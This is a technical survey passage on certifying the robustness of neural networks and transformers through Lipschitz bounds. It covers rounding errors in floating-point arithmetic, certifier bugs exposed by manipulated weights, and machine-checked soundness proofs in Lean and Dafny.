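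Even the bound of 10 guarantees less than it appears to, because it limits only the RMS change in the scores over the whole vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an RMS change of 1 can change the gap between two scores by up to $\sqrt{2\times50{,}257}\approx317$. The bound therefore certifies a prediction with a margin of 1 only for embedding changes of RMS norm up to $1/3{,}170$, or 0.03 per cent of a unit-norm embedding. Two unrelated embeddings of unit norm are about 1.4 apart, so certifying a prediction against the replacement of a single word would require a margin of about 4,500.

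The bound of 10 also depends on every matrix norm staying within its cap. This model uses spectral normalisation, which divides each matrix by an estimate of its norm. The estimate comes from two steps of power iteration and can be too low. Newhouse and colleagues report that in practice the norms exceed the cap by around 10 per cent. An MLP multiplies two such norms and attention up to four, so their constants can be 21 and 46 per cent larger than the caps imply. If every matrix were 10 per cent over, the bound for the whole model would be about 15. Computing an upper bound on each final norm, for instance with Gram iteration, would remove this uncertainty.

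### Lowering the Jacobian norm on training data

A gentler approach keeps the standard architecture and adds a penalty to the training loss. JaSMin, the regulariser of Yudin and colleagues, penalises the softmax factor in their bound on the attention Jacobian. For each row of attention weights, it computes $g_1=p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, an upper bound on the norm of the softmax Jacobian, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest weights. It then sums the logarithm of the largest $g_1$ in each head over all heads and layers. Keeping $g_1$ below 0.1 forces the largest weight in a row to be either below 0.12 or above 0.88, so the penalty pushes each position towards spreading its attention widely or concentrating it on one token.

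A second version penalises the ratio of $g_1$ to $g_k$, where $g_k$ is the same expression applied to the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest weights. This favours rows with at least $k$ similar weights. It does not work directly with a causal mask, because the penalty is infinite at the first $k-1$ positions, which have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to.

On CIFAR-100, the first version raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 13.1 to 18.9 per cent under one gradient-based attack with pixel changes of up to 4/255. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent. Jacobian norms at the test images also fell.

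None of this proves a Lipschitz bound, because Yudin and colleagues measured the norms by power iteration at individual images, and the penalty acts only on training inputs. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by $t$. At $t=5$ and at $t=-5$, the softmax Jacobian has norm 0.013, the kind of small value that the penalty is meant to produce. But any continuous path from an input with $t=5$ to one with $t=-5$ passes through $t=0$, where the norm is 0.5. Training can move the data away from this steep region without removing it. The penalty also doesn't limit the other factors in the bound, including the norms of the weight matrices.

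AutoAttack, a stronger and standard combination of attacks, reduced the regularised model's accuracy to 3.6 per cent with changes of up to 2/255, compared with 2.1 per cent for the model trained without the penalty. Each successful attack is a counterexample to robustness on that image, so a sound verifier could certify the regularised model on at most 3.6 per cent of the test images at that radius.

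### Certification at scale without attention

Lipschitz certification has scaled to models with billions of parameters, but not to transformers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters that are 1-Lipschitz by construction. Their network doesn't use attention, which they say "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Instead, it moves information between image positions by shifting some channels one position sideways, up or down.

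With $X$ as the features at all positions, one block computes

$$\sigma\big(MR^\top\mathcal S(R(X+p))+b\big),$$

where $M$ and $R$ are orthogonal matrices, $\mathcal S$ is the shift, $p$ is a learned position signal and $b$ is a bias. The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. An orthogonal matrix preserves every distance, and so does the shift if entries that leave one edge re-enter at the other. Only the activation can shrink distances, so the whole block is 1-Lipschitz.

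The product of the layer constants is also a much tighter bound here than in an ordinary network, because orthogonal layers stretch all directions equally and the misalignment described earlier cannot arise between them. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts each channel and, if the entry is $-1$, flips its sign.

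To train such a network, the optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. The exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. Hu and colleagues speed this up by computing only the first few terms of the exponential's series. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

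They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the margin check succeeds at a given Euclidean radius. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, their results for separately trained models are:

| Model | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (earlier) | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
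| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet (earlier) | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt beats the best earlier model by only half a percentage point, although it used no generated images on ImageNet. Both radii are small for large images. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a Euclidean change of 1 spread evenly shifts each colour value by about two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255.

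### Where transformers stand

In their tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. The results above fit this judgement. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their text models, and Yudin and colleagues report only attacks and measured norms. LipNeXt has no attention, so it is not a counterexample.

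CertViT is worth checking because it aims to certify pretrained vision transformers, but its radii would need correcting for the low GELU constant noted earlier before any comparison.

Randomised smoothing can certify transformers, but in a different sense. It replaces a classifier with the majority vote of its predictions on many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading classes receive shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the vote, the result is stable within a Euclidean radius of

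$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula makes no assumption about the underlying model, so it applies to any transformer. But it certifies the vote rather than the transformer, it holds only with high probability because the shares come from sampling, and it says nothing about the Jacobian of any layer.

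In published results, enforcing a small deterministic bound greatly reduces a text model's accuracy. At 145 million parameters, next-token accuracy falls from 39.4 to 21.2 per cent, and the resulting bound of 10 is still far too weak to certify a word substitution. Some of this loss may be avoidable. The model with a bound of $10^{264}$ had activations far smaller than its bound allows, so a tighter calculation might prove a much smaller constant for the same weights. Newhouse and colleagues also report no 145-million-parameter model with a cap between 1 and 8, the range in which the bound rises from 10 to more than $10^{100}$.

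## Accounting for rounding in the certifier and the deployed model

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant bits (53 in float64, 24 in float32 and 11 in float16). Each operation rounds its exact result to the nearest such number. Rounding changes the result by at most a fraction $u$ of its size, unless the result is too large for the format or extremely close to zero. This fraction, called the unit roundoff, is about $10^{-16}$ in float64, $6\times10^{-8}$ in float32 and $5\times10^{-4}$ in float16.

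Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two ways. The program that computes $L$ may return a number that is too small. The deployed network also computes a slightly different function from the one $L$ describes, so even a correct $L$ can lead to a false certificate.

### Spectral norms from below and from above

Most of the derived bounds multiply spectral norms of weight matrices, so a single norm that is slightly too small can make the result invalid. The earlier example $A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ has spectral norm $\sqrt{45}\approx6.7082$. Power iteration and Gram iteration give these values for it:

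| Step | Power iteration from $(1,0)$ | Power iteration from $(1,-1)$ | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 2.2361 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 2.2361 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 2.2361 | 6.7083 |

The vector $(1,-1)$ is an eigenvector of $A^\top A$, so power iteration started there stays in that direction and keeps returning a third of the true norm. A random start almost never lies exactly in such a direction, but the estimate can still stall. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two largest singular values, each step increases the leading direction's share relative to the second by a factor of $(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2$. This factor is 9 for $A$, but only 1.02 when $\sigma_2$ is 1 per cent below $\sigma_1$. A program that stops when the estimate no longer changes may then stop too early.

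Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced for this purpose, starts with $G_0=A$ and computes $G_k=G_{k-1}^\top G_{k-1}$. Each product squares the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so

$$\|A\|_2=\|G_k\|_2^{1/2^k}\le\|G_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

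The right-hand side is an upper bound at every step, so the program can stop at any time. For a matrix with $r$ non-zero singular values, the bound is at most $r^{1/2^{k+1}}$ times the norm. With $r=768$ and twelve products, the bound is at most 0.08 per cent above the norm. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

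Simpler upper bounds, such as the Frobenius norm of the matrix itself, were 4 to 16 times too large on the hidden layers of the dense networks that Murray certified, including image classifiers. Multiplying these bounds over all layers inflated the Lipschitz bound by a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$.

### Keeping the upper bound above the norm

Gram iteration guarantees an upper bound only in exact arithmetic. Suppose a program computes the Frobenius norm of a matrix in float32 by adding up the squared entries one at a time. The first entry is 4,096 and a million others are 1. After the first entry, the sum is $2^{24}$. The next larger float32 number is $2^{24}+2$, so each time the program adds 1, the result rounds back to $2^{24}$. The program returns 4,096, although the true norm is 4,216. Very small entries can cause a worse failure, because their squares round to zero. *A Formally Verified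 Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that an earlier certifier returned Lipschitz constants of 0 for networks with very small weights.

One remedy is to compute with exact fractions, which avoids rounding but roughly doubles the length of the numerators and denominators with every Gram product. Even with the fractions shortened after each product and the resulting error added to the bound, one 512 × 3,072 matrix took tens of hours.

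Interval arithmetic is faster. It rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up after every operation. In the example, each addition of 1 now raises the upper limit by 2, and the final upper limit is 4,333, which is 2.8 per cent too high but valid. Intervals widen over long computations, so the working precision matters; in float64, this sum needs no rounding.

Murray computes each Gram product in ordinary float64 and bounds its total rounding error afterwards. If the columns of $G$ have $p$ entries, the computed product differs from $G^\top G$ by at most

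$$\big((1+u)^p-1\big)\,\|G\|_F^2$$

in the Frobenius norm, plus a tiny term for results near zero. For $p=3{,}072$, the factor in front is $3.4\times10^{-13}$. The program divides each product by a number $c_k$ to keep its entries moderate, and records a bound $\delta_k$ on the combined error of the product and the division. The rescaled matrices then satisfy

$$\|G_{k-1}\|_2^2\le c_k\big(\|G_k\|_2+\delta_k\big).$$

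The program starts from an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the last matrix and works back to the first, taking square roots and rounding them up. It does this in exact fractions, which adds little time because the slow matrix products are already done. If an entry overflows, the program does not issue a certificate. The computation took 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 network, whose largest matrix is the one that had taken tens of hours. The norms agreed with the exact-fraction results to within a relative difference of $3.5\times10^{-11}$.

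The weight matrices of a small transformer are no harder. GPT-2 small's MLP matrices are 768 by 3,072, and the iteration can work in the smaller dimension. Some of the attention bounds use the norm of a product, such as $W_K^\top W_Q$ or $W_OW_V$, so a sound program also has to account for the rounding error in forming that product before the iteration starts.

### Why a floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant

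In exact arithmetic, the function $t\mapsto(t+2^{24})-2^{24}$ returns $t$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, $t=1$ gives 0 because $1+2^{24}$ rounds down to $2^{24}$. The next float32 number, $1+2^{-23}$, gives 2, so the output changes almost 17 million times as much as the input. A largest ratio exists because float32 has finitely many values, but no certificate could use a constant that large.

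The result also depends on the order of operations. If the program subtracts $2^{24}$ from itself before adding $t$, it returns exactly $t$. Parallel hardware can add the same terms in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can produce different outputs for the same input.

This causes a problem even for verifiers that account for their own rounding. An interval analysis that computes $(2^{24}-2^{24})+1$ gets $[1,1]$, which correctly bounds the real-number result. A device that computes $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ in float32 returns 0, which lies outside that interval. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour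 accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly.

### Counterexamples to certificates with exact constants

A Lipschitz certificate usually has some slack because $L$ overestimates how fast the margin can fall. Murray tested whether this slack is enough to cover the network's rounding error. He attacked Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which computes its constants and checks the margin in exact fractions, on three ordinary image classifiers running in float32.

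When the inputs were unrestricted, a search found counterexamples for all three networks. Each counterexample is a pair of inputs that the network classifies differently, although the certifier had declared one of them safe at the distance separating the two. These distances were between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, and between $4\times10^{-4}$ and $9\times10^{-3}$ when the same networks ran in float16.

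A second search used real test images and the usual radii: 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. It allowed only images with standard 8-bit pixel values and found no counterexample for the three naturally trained networks.

The result changed when Murray assumed an adversary who chooses the weights. He added $10^6$ to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the output layer a bias that cancels it. Biases do not enter the Lipschitz constant, and in exact arithmetic the additions barely affect the outputs. But float32 numbers near $10^6$ are 0.0625 apart, and sums of them accumulate large rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier marked 9,549 of the 10,000 images as safe, and the search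 refuted 24 of those certificates.

Similar changes produced 204 refuted certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. All these counts are lower bounds, since the search can miss counterexamples. For an ordinary network, the practical risk at these radii appears small. But someone who receives a network from an untrusted source can't rely on the exact constant alone, because the original and manipulated versions have the same constant.

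### Bounding the deviation over the whole ball

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs. Let $m$ be the exact margin over a rival class and $\hat m$ the margin that the floating-point network produces. Suppose the two differ by at most $E_{\text{centre}}$ at the input $x$, and by at most $E_{\text{ball}}$ at every input within distance $e$ of it. For any such input $x'$,

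$$\hat m(x')\ge m(x')-E_{\text{ball}}\ge m(x)-Le-E_{\text{ball}}\ge\hat m(x)-E_{\text{centre}}-Le-E_{\text{ball}} .$$

The classification is safe if the last expression is positive for every rival class. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.5, $L=5$ and $e=0.2$, the exact check leaves 0.5 of slack, so the new check succeeds only if the two rounding errors total less than 0.5.

The proof accounts for rounding twice because the Lipschitz bound applies only to the exact margins. The measured rounding error at $x$ could replace $E_{\text{centre}}$, but $E_{\text{ball}}$ has to cover inputs on which the model has not been run.

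The program calculates the errors layer by layer. For a ReLU layer with weights $W$, bias $b$ and $n$ inputs, let $r$ bound the length of the exact input vector and $D$ its deviation due to earlier rounding. The deviation after the layer is at most

$$D'=\big(\|W\|_2+\kappa\|W^{\text{abs}}\|_2\big)D+\kappa\,\|W^{\text{abs}}\|_2\,r+u|b|,\qquad\kappa=(1+u)^{n+1}-1,$$

plus a tiny term for results near zero. $W^{\text{abs}}$ contains the absolute values of the weights. It appears because rounding errors depend on the size of each product in a sum, even if the products then cancel. The first term is the inherited deviation, stretched by the layer, and the others are fresh errors. Before using this formula, the program checks that no number in the layer can overflow for any input in the ball.

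The bound on each sum holds for any order of addition, so it remains valid when parallel hardware adds the terms in a different order. The bound still requires every operation to round to the nearest number in the stated format.

For a square layer of width 768 with spectral norm 1, no bias, and weights of equal size and random sign, $\|W^{\text{abs}}\|_2$ is about 13.9. If the input has length 27.7, the fresh error in float32 is at most 0.018. In float16 the same formula gives a bound of 175, more than six times the length of the input, so Murray's certifier certifies nothing in float16. The certifier also rejects any layer where $nu\ge1$. In bfloat16, a format with 8 significant bits that is common in language models, that condition rules out every layer with 256 or more inputs.

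### The cost in certified accuracy

For float32, the table gives the percentage of test examples that are correctly classified and certified. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
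| CIFAR-10 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The measurements in the last column come from running the same network in float64. The distance between the float32 and float64 results at $x$, plus a small bound on the float64 error, replaces the worst-case deviation at the centre. The float64 run also gives the actual lengths of the hidden vectors at $x$. Adding the most these vectors can change within the ball gives a smaller $r$ for every layer. The result is still a proof for the whole ball. Certifying an image takes 5 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

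The check rejects all the counterexamples, and at the usual radii it certifies no image for the manipulated networks.

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are long compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the vectors, while the term $Le$ grows with the radius. The input length is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. Transformers will probably have the same problem, because in the regions that Ataei tested, each token moved by 0.1 to 1 per cent of its length, so its length was 100 to 1,000 times the radius.

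Outward-rounded intervals reduce the share of certified images far more in the same setting. Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, a verifier that carries linear bounds back through the network in interval arithmetic. GPUPoly certified 41.26 per cent of CIFAR-10 images in float64, on a smaller input set, but only 0.02 per cent in float32. Much of this drop came from the verifier's own low precision, but even a float64 version that underestimated the network's float32 rounding certified only 3.00 per cent. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances compound as it works back through the layers.

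### Why the method does not yet cover transformers

Murray's theory applies to dense layers followed by an activation that acts on each entry separately and adds no rounding error. ReLU qualifies because it returns either its input or zero. GELU and SiLU compute exponentials or similar functions, which are rounded, and softmax also combines all the entries in a row. A residual connection adds another rounded sum. Murray expects rounded activations and residual connections each to add one more term to the bound, but neither extension exists yet.

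An extra term is not enough for attention, because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Both factors of each product already contain rounding errors, whereas a dense layer's weights are exact. Any Lipschitz constant for attention in such an argument must also hold on an input set that contains the rounded hidden states.

Rounding also depends on the software that runs the model. A fused kernel, which computes several steps of a layer in one program (for example the scores, the softmax and the weighted average), can round at different points from the separate operations in a proof. Accelerators often multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which should make the errors much smaller than those in a pure float16 analysis. Murray leaves both cases to future work. Even for his small networks, he used a plain single-threaded program instead of TensorFlow,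 because TensorFlow replaces the smallest float32 numbers with zero. He extends the bounds to cover this behaviour, but has not machine-checked the extension.

Even in a complete theory, the constants that bound error growth at each step would multiply across the stack. Suppose each of the 24 residual steps in a twelve-block stack adds a new float32 error of 0.018, as in the example layer, and can triple the error it inherits. The final deviation bound is then about 2.5 billion in float32 and about 5 in float64. If each step instead multiplies inherited errors by at most 1.1, the bounds are 1.6 in float32 and $3\times10^{-9}$ in float64.

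### Which parts of a block amplify rounding errors

*Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tracks rounding errors through a pre-normalisation transformer with one causal attention head and a ReLU MLP per block. Its error measure is the largest relative error in any entry.

In this analysis, RMSNorm at most doubles the relative error of its input, to first order, and adds a fresh error of $(d/2+3)u$, which is $2.3\times10^{-5}$ for $d=768$ in float32. LayerNorm can amplify the error much more because subtracting the mean can cause cancellation. If a token's entries are near 100 and one of them is only 0.1 from the mean, the bound on the amplification is about 3,000. The adversarial biases rely on the same kind of cancellation.

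The factor is large partly because the error is measured relative to each entry, and an entry close to the mean can have a large relative error but a small absolute one. When errors are measured by Euclidean length, LayerNorm amplifies relative error by at most $|x|/|x_c|$, where $x_c$ is the token $x$ minus its mean. This ratio is about 1 when the mean is near zero, and 167 when the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 0.6.

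Softmax can turn relative errors in the scores into larger relative errors in the attention weights. If no score exceeds $s$ in absolute value, the relative error grows by a factor of at most $2s$. Scores in the earlier example head could reach 96, and rounding such scores to float16 can change a weight by about 6 per cent, before counting any error from computing the scores. Budzinskiy and colleagues therefore recommend computing the scores and the softmax in higher precision than the rest of the computation.

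Their experiments support this focus on the scores. In random networks of width 20, they multiplied $W_K^\top W_Q$ by a range of factors. The final error grew roughly linearly with the factor in ten-layer networks and roughly quadratically in twenty-layer networks. When they fed unnormalised tokens to a single attention layer, the error grew with the square of the tokens' norm, as the layer's Lipschitz bound does.

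The average error also grew almost exponentially with depth, up to 40 layers. The median was orders of magnitude lower, so a few bad cases dominated the average. Small errors in a handful of test runs are therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

None of this amounts to a certificate. The main theorem leaves out terms of order $u^2$ and applies to one input at a time. For RMSNorm, its bound contains the factor

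$$\frac{9^{L}}{8}\,(6n+23d+D_{\text{mlp}})\,u,$$

where $L$ is here the number of blocks and $D_{\text{mlp}}$ the width of the MLP. With GPT-2 small's dimensions and 1,024 tokens, this factor alone is 57 million in float32, and the remaining factors can only increase it.

The theorem also requires $W_K^\top W_Q$ to be invertible. In GPT-2 small, this matrix measures 768 by 768 for each head but has rank at most 64, so the condition fails. The requirement comes from using relative errors, which can be arbitrarily large for a score near zero. Softmax responds only to absolute changes in the scores, and bounding those requires no inverse. To first order, the absolute error of a score is at most

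$$(2d+d_k+1)\,u\,\frac{\|W_K^{\text{abs}}\|_2\,\|W_Q^{\text{abs}}\|_2\,R^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

for exact input tokens of length at most $R$. For the example head with $R=27.7$, if its query and key weights have equal size and random signs, this is about 0.35 in float32 and $7\times10^{-10}$ in float64. An error of 0.35 in each score could double the ratio between two attention weights, so a worst-case proof for this head would need float64 scores or a tighter error analysis.

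## Turning an accepted certificate into a machine-checked theorem

A program that bounds a layer's Jacobian over a region can save its intermediate results, such as the range of every hidden value, as a certificate. A simpler program, called the checker, can then test the certificate without repeating the search that produced it. To conclude from the checker's acceptance that the bound holds at every input in the region, we also need to prove a soundness theorem, which states that the checker accepts a certificate only if the claimed bound is true.

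### The theorem, and one neuron worked through

In a form close to Lean's own, the theorem for a layer is:

```lean
theorem check_sound (W : Weights) (B : Box) (L : ℚ) (c : Certificate)
    (h : check W B L c = true) :
    ∀ X ∈ B.toSet,
      DifferentiableAt ℝ (layer W) X ∧ ‖fderiv ℝ (layer W) X‖ ≤ L
```

Here `W` contains the weights, `B` describes the input box with finitely many fractions, and `c` is the certificate. `layer W` is the layer as a function on real numbers, and `fderiv` gives its Jacobian. The theorem covers all weights, boxes and certificates, so it has to be proved only once, and each new certificate needs only a run of `check`.

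The differentiability condition is easy to leave out. Mathlib sets `fderiv` to 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 has `fderiv` equal to 0 everywhere. It satisfies the norm bound with $L=0$ but has no finite Lipschitz constant. With the condition included, the norm bound implies a Lipschitz bound by the mean value inequality, because a box is convex. A layer with ReLU fails the condition at its kinks, so its soundness theorem should conclude the Lipschitz bound directly.

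A single neuron is enough to show the whole route. Let

$$f(x)=v\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(wx+b),\qquad w=3,\quad b=-1,\quad v=4,\qquad 1\le x\le2 .$$

The sigmoid's slope is at most $1/4$, so $|f'|\le12/4=3$ for every $x$. On this interval $z=wx+b$ is at least 2, where the sigmoid is flatter. The certificate consists of a lower limit `lo` for $z$ and an upper limit `s` for the slope, and the checker compares fractions:

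```lean
def check (w b v p q L : ℚ) (c : Cert) : Bool :=
  decide (0 ≤ c.lo ∧ c.lo ≤ w*p + b ∧ c.lo ≤ w*q + b ∧
          1 ≤ c.s * (3 + c.lo + c.lo^2/2) ∧ |v*w| * c.s ≤ L)
```

where `p` and `q` are the ends of the interval. Suppose the claim is $L=7/4$ and the certificate is `lo = 2`, `s = 1/7`. The comparisons are $0\le2$, $2\le2$, $2\le5$, $1\le1$ and $12/7\le7/4$. The last is true because $48\le49$, so the checker accepts.

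The soundness proof shows that these comparisons suffice. A linear function on an interval is smallest at one of the ends, so $z\ge$ `lo` throughout. The slope of the sigmoid is $1/(2+e^z+e^{-z})$, and $e^z\ge1+z+z^2/2$ for $z\ge0$, so the slope is at most $1/(3+z+z^2/2)$, which the fourth comparison bounds by `s`. By the chain rule, $|f'(x)|$ is $|vw|$ times the slope, and the last comparison bounds this by $L$. So $|f'(x)|\le7/4$ for every real $x$ between 1 and 2, not only for the numbers a computer can represent.

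Nobody has to trust the program that proposed the certificate. If it proposes `lo = 3` to get a smaller slope bound, the checker rejects the certificate because $z=2$ at $x=1$. The checker also rejects some true bounds. The largest slope of $f$ on the interval is 1.26, but the checker rejects every bound below $12/7\approx1.71$ because its estimate of $e^z$ is crude.

### What the proof needs for a transformer layer

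For a transformer layer, the same argument depends on several separate results, and a gap in any of them leaves the conclusion unproved.

The formal definition of the layer has to match the layer that runs, even in small details. Castin and colleagues' bound that doesn't depend on $n$ fails once the attention has a causal mask, and adding $\epsilon$ to the sum of squares instead of the mean changes LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant by a factor of $\sqrt d$. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, and warns that a certificate for the wrong mask or axis order is valid for a different computation. The library makes the mask part of the definition of attention and the shape part of each tensor's type, so Lean rejects a product of matrices whose shapes don't fit.

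Type checking does not catch a transposed square matrix. PyTorch's linear layer stores a matrix as outputs by inputs, while the usual code for GPT-2 stores it as inputs by outputs, and an importer that confuses the two layouts can certify a false bound. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ has operator norm 9 when we measure vectors by their largest absolute entry, but its transpose has norm 7, so the importer would certify 7 for a layer whose constant is 9.

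The proof then needs the correct formula for the derivative and bounds on every operation in that formula over the whole input set. Bounds on the layer's outputs are not enough, since a function can stay in a narrow range and still be steep. A lemma must also turn the bounds on the Jacobian's entries or blocks into a bound on its operator norm, for the norms named in the theorem.

For a stack of layers, the proof also has to combine the layers. The Lean file of Basu and colleagues proves their error formula for two layers, but the induction to $L$ layers is only in the text. The induction is routine, but a machine-checked theorem about a twelve-layer model has to include it.

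The numbers in `W` have to be the weights of the deployed model. Every float32 number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so an importer can copy it exactly, but converting it to a short decimal can change its value. The float32 number closest to 0.1 is $13{,}421{,}773/2^{27}$, or about 0.1000000015, so a theorem about a weight of $1/10$ concerns a slightly different network. A cryptographic hash can tie a certificate to one weight file, but it doesn't show that the importer read the file correctly.

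Even then, the theorem applies only to the model in real arithmetic. Extending it to the model as it runs requires a bound on the deviation caused by rounding over the input set, as in Murray's certifier.

### A complete proof for dense networks

Tobler and colleagues have the most complete chain from weights to guarantee, for dense ReLU networks. They began by attacking an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, and showed that a proof about the method is not enough because the program can have bugs. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST classifier and doubled those of the last. This barely changes the true Lipschitz constants, but a bug made the certifier compute far smaller ones. It then reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and safe against changes of Euclidean length up to 1.58. For 8,682 of the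 images declared safe, they found a change within that distance that altered the classification. Another bug made the certifier accept any output whose class scores were all equal, at any radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each function must guarantee and an automatic prover checks the code against the statement. Write $N$ for the network, $v'$ for an output and $e$ for the radius. The program answers "Certified" only if

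$$N(v)=v'\ \text{ and }\ \|u-v\|\le e\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathrm{ArgMax}\,N(u)=\mathrm{ArgMax}\,v'$$

for all inputs $u$ and $v$. The proof covers the code that computes the Lipschitz bounds as well as the margin check.

The proof compares distances directly instead of using a Jacobian, so it needs no derivative at the kinks. For the layers before the last, it uses the product of their operator norms. To bound the gap between scores $i$ and $j$, the program multiplies this product by the length of the difference between rows $i$ and $j$ of the last matrix. These bounds hold for every input, so the Lipschitz constant doesn't require an input set. Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a proof for a transformer can't avoid the input set in the same way.

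The formal network is a list of matrices without biases. Its arithmetic is exact because Dafny compiles real numbers to fractions of unlimited length. The theorem requires $N(v)=v'$, but a deployed model returns a rounded $v'$ that usually differs from the exact $N(v)$, so the theorem usually does not cover the input $v$. A user also has to trust Dafny's prover and compiler, and to supply the right weights.

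### Proofs about output ranges

TorchLean has soundness theorems of the kind described above, but for output ranges. It turns a model into a graph of operations with a fixed mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph to run, differentiate and bound the model. The *Verification* chapter of TorchLean's guide describes the main theorem for interval bound propagation, `cert_encloses_semantics`. Suppose that, for each operation, the output lies in the computed interval whenever the inputs lie in theirs. Then, by induction over the graph, every value lies in its interval for every input in the box. TorchLean has similar theorems for CROWN's linear bounds.

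According to the guide, the interval theorem covers addition, subtraction, entrywise multiplication, ReLU, linear layers, multiplication by a stored matrix, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine. The list does not include softmax or LayerNorm. TorchLean can compute intervals for more operations, but according to the guide, some of the additional rules are heuristics without a guarantee. The library changes quickly, and the guide refers readers to the header of the proof file `GraphCertSoundness` for the authoritative list.

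TorchLean's *TransformerEncoderVerify* example builds a small fixed graph with softmax, residual additions, LayerNorm and a two-layer ReLU network. It lets every input entry vary by a set amount around a fixed point and checks an interval certificate in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The certificate gives output ranges but does not bound any derivative. Despite the example's name, the interval theorem does not turn an accepted certificate into a proof of those ranges, because softmax and LayerNorm are missing from the list of proved operations. TorchLean propagates derivative bounds for networks trained to satisfy a differential equation, but its guide describes no such calculation for attention.

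TorchLean's checker recomputes the bounds and accepts a certificate if its claimed bounds match the recomputed ones within a tolerance. If the certificate claims an upper limit of 0.5, the recomputed limit is 0.5000004, and the tolerance is $10^{-6}$, the checker accepts the certificate even though the output might reach 0.5000004. A sound conclusion has to use the recomputed limit or enlarge the claimed one by the tolerance. If the checker also uses the accepted numbers as inputs to later operations, the theorem has to account for how much those operations can magnify the difference.

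LeanCert, a Lean library for numerical proofs, follows the pattern of the one-neuron example. An unproved search proposes a certificate, a checker tests it, and a soundness theorem yields a statement about real numbers, such as $e^x\cos x\le3$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Its file *Transformer Components* proves that the true outputs of LayerNorm and of GELU, in the tanh version that GPT-2 uses, lie in the computed intervals. Neither operation is on TorchLean's list.

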